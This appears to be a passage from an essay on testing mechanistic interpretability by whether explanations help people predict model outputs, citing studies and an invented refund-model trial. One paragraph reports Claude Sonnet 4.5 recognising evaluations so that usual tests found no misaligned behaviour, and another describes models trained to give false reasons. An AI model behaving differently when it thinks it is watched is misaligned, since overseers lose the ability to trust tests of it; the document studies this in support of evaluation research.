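Researchers usually test predictions about interventions. For example, if they think a component compares two numbers, they change its activity and check whether the model's answer changes as expected. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that they rarely predict a model's outputs on unseen inputs. Being able to make one kind of prediction doesn't guarantee being able to make the other. Knowing that addition fails when a certain component is disabled doesn't tell anyone which sums the intact model will get wrong. A correct account of a component's normal role can also give a wrong prediction about disabling it, because other components may take over. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this "hydra effect" among the reasons why interventions are hard to interpret.

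Lee and colleagues give an example in which only new inputs can show what a mechanism does. Suppose that in the data for a translation model, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the Spanish masculine article. It could be responding to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the person's gender, which would not. Both interpretations fit every sentence in the data, so a test that distinguishes them has to include sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs.

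Understanding a mechanism also can't improve predictions that people could already make. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, proved a limit on the possible gain:

$$0 \le A^*(D, W) - A^*(D) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, X)}$$

$A^*$ is the best accuracy an ideal reasoner could reach. $D$ is everything the baseline group sees, $W$ is the added information about the model's internals, $X$ is the test input and $Y$ is the model's output. $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who already has $D$ and $X$. If $I$ is zero, even a perfect account of the mechanism doesn't improve accuracy. The formula also implies that extra information never lowers an ideal reasoner's accuracy, though it can lower people's, as it did when SHAP scores led participants in an earlier experiment to do worse than chance.

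The premise is therefore true only if the person couldn't already make the prediction and knows how to use the account.

### The closest existing trial

*Pando* comes closest to a controlled simulation test of mechanistic tools, although its simulators were language models. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024, to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each input listed ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and each rule used one to four of them. A third of the models also learned to give true reasons for their answers, a third to give false reasons that cited irrelevant fields, and the rest learned only to answer.

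GPT-5.1 received ten inputs and the explained model's answers, either with or without one interpretability tool's output for those inputs, and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs. The tools never ran on these test inputs, so their output couldn't reveal the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Added to the ten examples | Model trained to give no reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
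|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attributions | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |

(Relevance patching is a refinement of gradient attribution. Circuit tracing produces attribution graphs. The logit lens shows which words the model would favour if it stopped at an earlier layer.)

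Both attribution methods helped, gradients by about 3 points and relevance patching by 4 to 6. The tools most closely associated with mechanistic interpretability did not help. Zhong and colleagues describe them as within about one point of the baseline, but circuit tracing was 2.3 points below it for the models that gave true reasons. Each score is uncertain by about 2 points, so that gap isn't good evidence that circuit tracing did harm. When the models had learned to describe their own rules truthfully, asking them worked better than any of the tools.

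Circuits may still be useful for prediction despite these results. GPT-5.1 received a tool's raw output for ten inputs, not an account of a circuit that somebody had studied and tested. The autoencoders came from an existing collection, so they may have had no features for rules that the models learned later. Zhong and colleagues recommend finding better ways to present circuit-tracing results. But an AI agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the predictions, and it beat relevance patching by only one or two points and found no new source of useful information.

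*Pando* also shows how a test can miss knowledge. When the rules used four fields and the models gave no reasons, relevance patching raised accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Always giving the model's more common answer would have scored between 50% and 60%. But the inferred rules' score for naming the right fields, which penalises both missing and irrelevant fields, rose from 34% to 57%. GPT-5.1 had learned more about which fields mattered, but not the exact cut-offs or how the fields combined. Nora had the same problem with her attribution chart in the invented bank example. Researchers who measure only output accuracy could conclude that such an explanation taught people almost nothing.

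The gain from an explanation also depends on how many examples the baseline group has seen. With three examples instead of ten, the gain from relevance patching rose to about 10 points, except for models that gave true reasons. Studies should therefore report the gain for more than one number of examples.

### What the record of attribution methods adds

The failures of attribution methods are weak evidence that circuits will fail too. Many of the studies were too small to rule out moderate benefits, and Grad-CAM clearly helped people predict the husky classifier. In *Pando*, attribution methods were the tools that worked. Researchers also test circuits differently. Someone may trust a heatmap because it highlights the dog, but circuit researchers usually disable or swap components and measure the effect.

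These intervention tests have their own problems, which are a better reason to ask for predictions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched for circuits for six tasks in five language models. When they built circuits from large components, disabling a task's circuit lowered accuracy more than disabling random components. But with the more common of their two search methods, disabling another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much, with a difference of only 0.7 points. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical), the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A circuit can therefore pass the usual test without revealing much about how the model does that particular task.

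Intervention results can also be less certain than they look. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that researchers usually report a single number, even when they watched the results come in or changed the evaluation along the way. That makes it hard to tell a stable effect from chance. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful mechanistic explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of input.

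Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view of its own work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed a model's activity. It later concluded that it had learned far more from objective tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they generally didn't. The team now recommends checking research against such tasks. One of its examples is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, which is close to counterfactual simulation.

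So the conclusion doesn't depend on the record of attribution methods, but it does need to be narrower. If researchers claim to explain how a model produces some behaviour, their explanation should help people predict that behaviour on new inputs, including inputs where the baseline does badly. Exploratory work doesn't have to meet this standard. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want researchers to judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible, but agree that not every project needs an immediate use.

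### Small claims and large circuits

A claim about one component may not be meant to predict the whole model's output, and such a claim should be tested with a smaller prediction. If the claim is that a feature responds to dates, people can predict its activity on new texts, as in the neuron studies. If the claim is that a component helps with addition, people can predict that disabling it will harm addition more than other tasks. Li and Subramani's results suggest that many claims of the second kind would fail.

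Some claims are also meant to help change a model rather than predict its behaviour. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its usual tests found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become better at recognising tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, researchers then subtracted a pattern of internal activity linked to this recognition, and misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. They didn't need a full account of the model to do this. But the result implies a testable prediction that the model will sometimes misbehave in situations it doesn't recognise as tests.

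Size is a harder problem. In Li and Subramani's main analysis, the circuit for a single input consisted of the top 10% of units, which is about 23,000 to 35,000 when the units are individual neurons. Nobody can follow a circuit of that size by hand, even if it is completely correct. Keeping only the neurons that appear in the circuits for at least half of a task's inputs wouldn't help much, because these typically made up about 4% of each input's circuit.

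Researchers can test the circuit and its description separately. Software can run the circuit on new inputs and compare its answers with the full model's. Zhang's study of the name task did this and found that the circuits rarely reproduced the model's mistakes. If the circuit passes, researchers can test whether a short description of it helps people predict the model better. If it doesn't help, the description isn't usable, which counts against any claim that people now understand the model, but not against the circuit itself.

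Writing a description of a circuit is itself difficult. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) say in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that researchers have made much more progress in locating circuits automatically than in explaining what their parts do. Their AI agent observes each component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening. It produced useful descriptions on 84 partly artificial circuits, though none of the four language models they tried as the agent was consistently best. Such agents could write the descriptions for a simulation test, which would show whether the descriptions help people predict the model.

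### When the baseline is already good

People can often predict a capable model's output by working out the right answer, which leaves little room for a description of the model's circuits to help. Researchers can balance the test by including cases where the model errs. They can also choose inputs for which two plausible rules for the model's behavior give different predictions. They should choose these inputs in advance and also report results on ordinary inputs.

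The baseline should also include simpler ways of getting the same information. Orgad and colleagues criticise researchers for "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with each other and not with simple alternatives such as prompting. For a prediction test, the simple alternatives are asking the model to explain itself and studying more of its outputs. If *Pando* had left out the models' own stated reasons, relevance patching would have appeared to add 6 points on the models that gave true reasons, but simply asking those models added almost 9.

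The circuit account could still be true, and may help engineers edit the model, even if nobody can find inputs where it improves prediction more than these alternatives do. But engineers couldn't then cite better prediction as evidence that they understand the model.

### Predicting correctly from the wrong mechanism

An account can also improve predictions when it is wrong about the mechanism. For example, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a model could classify all of them correctly either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting.

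The researchers then tested strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are nested incorrectly. Most models consistently followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule, but a few followed an unplanned rule based only on the first bracket. The models' attention patterns on familiar strings helped predict which rule they would follow. Models with an attention head that tracked where the nesting went wrong were much more likely to use the nesting rule.

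The most common type of tracking head made models follow the nesting rule less closely, even though its presence predicted that they would follow it. When the researchers forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, models with this type of head followed the rule more closely than before. The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so a test on familiar strings would have missed this effect.

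Li and colleagues conclude that predicting a model's behaviour is worthwhile whether or not the account is causally correct. That is true for some purposes, but their predictions relied on a pattern across hundreds of models whose behaviour on new strings they could check, and an auditor usually has only one model. The pattern could also disappear in models trained differently if the heads are only a side effect of learning the rule.

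Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that the most reliable internal signs of whether a language model would answer correctly were features that played a distinctive causal role. This doesn't contradict the bracket study, since non-causal signs can be informative even if they are less reliable on average. Huang, Tao and colleagues' predictors use the model's internal activity on the test input itself, which makes them useful for monitoring a model, but this isn't forward simulation.

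A good prediction score therefore can't establish a mechanism, so researchers still need interventions. Bugaud combines prediction with intervention in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*. Researchers first register a prediction based on the mechanism and test it blind on models they haven't examined. They then intervene on the mechanism with proper controls, and finally test whether the claim holds on unfamiliar data. The procedure doesn't test whether another person can use the account, but researchers could add a simulation test that does.

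### Who should take the test

Circuit diagrams are for specialists, so it would be unfair to reject one because crowdworkers couldn't read it. According to Orgad and colleagues, developers need analyses that help them change a model's behaviour, doctors need explanations in medical terms, and auditors need summaries of the whole system. A study should recruit participants from the group that the explanation is claimed to help.

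Expertise may not solve the problem, since Borowski and colleagues' experts predicted how units would respond no better than novices did. Orgad and colleagues complain that developers get results like "layers 7 and 9 interact together" when they need something more specific. An expert may understand such a result and still be unable to predict what the model will do.

### A hypothetical trial

The following model, circuit and trial are invented. An online shop uses a small language model to answer refund requests with "refund" or "refuse". The shop's policy is to refund any item that breaks within 30 days of delivery, and the model nearly always seems to follow it.

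A research team claims to have found the circuit responsible. One set of attention heads finds the first date in the message, another finds the last date, and later components compare them. The model gives a refund if the gap is 30 days or less, whatever the dates refer to. In most messages, the first date is the delivery and the last is the day the item broke, so the circuit and the policy give the same answer. They disagree on messages like these:

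| Message | Policy | Circuit account |
|---|---|---|
| My kettle arrived on 2 March and broke on 10 March. I'm moving house on 20 May, so please reply before then. | refund (8 days) | refuse (79 days) |
| My kettle arrived on 2 March and broke on 25 April. My sister's arrived on 10 March and still works. | refuse (54 days) | refund (8 days) |

The team writes 20 test messages like these, ten of each kind, plus 20 with extra dates that don't change the answer. It writes all 40 before running the model on any of them, so that it can't keep only the messages on which the circuit account succeeded. If the model follows the account on only about half of the 20 disputed messages, the account has failed and there is no reason to recruit anyone. Suppose the model follows it on 18 of them.

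All participants study the same 16 messages with the model's outputs. Four contain extra dates that make the policy and the circuit disagree, so people have a fair chance of discovering the rule without help. The team randomly assigns participants to four groups:

- **Examples only.** They see nothing else.
- **Placebo.** They also read an accurate account of how the same model recognises which language a message is in. It has the same length and style of diagram as the real account but doesn't mention dates or refunds. The two circuits may well share components, given Li and Subramani's results, but the text says nothing about how the model decides on refunds.
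- **Behavioural summary.** They read a description of the model's refund decisions by someone who could send it messages and see its answers, but not look inside. This person had as much time as the team that found the circuit.
- **Circuit account.** They read the team's description.

Everyone can keep their text on the screen and use a date calculator, so the test doesn't depend on memory or arithmetic. None of the texts discusses a test message.

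The main outcome is accuracy on the 20 disputed messages, where the correct answer is the model's actual output, even when it contradicts the circuit. The team also reports accuracy on the other 20 and asks participants to describe the model's rule. It would need about 90 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% accuracy with the behavioural summary and 70% with the circuit account. This assumes that answers from the same person are as similar as they were among people with fully faithful heatmaps in Baer and colleagues' experiment.

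| Result on the disputed messages | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The circuit group beats the other three | Looking inside the model produced usable information that the other groups lacked |
| The circuit and summary groups do equally well, and both beat the other two | Knowing the rule helps, but nobody had to look inside the model to find it |
| The circuit group beats examples only, but not the placebo | The gain may come from extra attention or effort |
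| The circuit group does no better than examples only | People can't use this account, although the circuit itself predicts the model well |
| The circuit group does worse than examples only | The account confuses people or leads them to apply the wrong rule |

For the second and fourth results, the team would have to check that the confidence interval excludes a difference large enough to matter.

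The comparison between the circuit account and the behavioural summary is the most demanding and the most informative. Someone who happened to try a message with an unrelated date could find the same quirk without looking inside the model. The circuit account might also help only because it includes one plain sentence saying that the model compares the first and last dates. That would still be a success for mechanistic interpretability if people studying only the model's behaviour had missed this fact.

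Even a clear win wouldn't prove that the named heads cause the model's decision. The team would also have to change the activity that supposedly represents the last date and check that the decision changes to match. In the kettle message with the 20 May move, replacing that date's activity with the activity for 10 March should turn the refusal into a refund.

### What carries over and what has to change

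Baselines, unseen inputs, balanced test items and checks for leakage need almost no adaptation for mechanistic interpretability. The attribution graph for a test prompt would reveal the model's answer, so participants should see graphs only for other prompts, as the simulators did in *Pando*. It is especially important to include enough model errors when testing circuits, because researchers usually find circuits by studying a task the model does well.

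Simulation tests of mechanistic interpretability have to give participants more time and better tools than earlier studies did. Most participants in those studies spent a few seconds or minutes on each explanation and had to work things out in their heads. An auditor would have hours or days, could search through features with software and could choose new inputs to try. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting the simulator choose its own inputs, since random examples often miss the informative parts of a complicated rule. The baseline group would need the same time and freedom, or the study would measure the benefit of experimenting with the model and not only the benefit of the explanations.

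What people predict has to match the claim:

| Claim | What people should predict | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| A feature responds to a certain topic | Its activity on new texts, including weak activity | Examples of texts that activate it |
| A component carries out one step of a task | What happens to this task and others when someone disables or swaps it | Random components and another task's circuit |
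| A circuit produces a behaviour | The model's output on new inputs, including its mistakes | Examples, a placebo and a behavioural summary |

Recruiting specialists limits the size of a study. With 20 experts per group instead of 90 people, the refund trial could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more, so it makes sense to screen the accounts with language models first.
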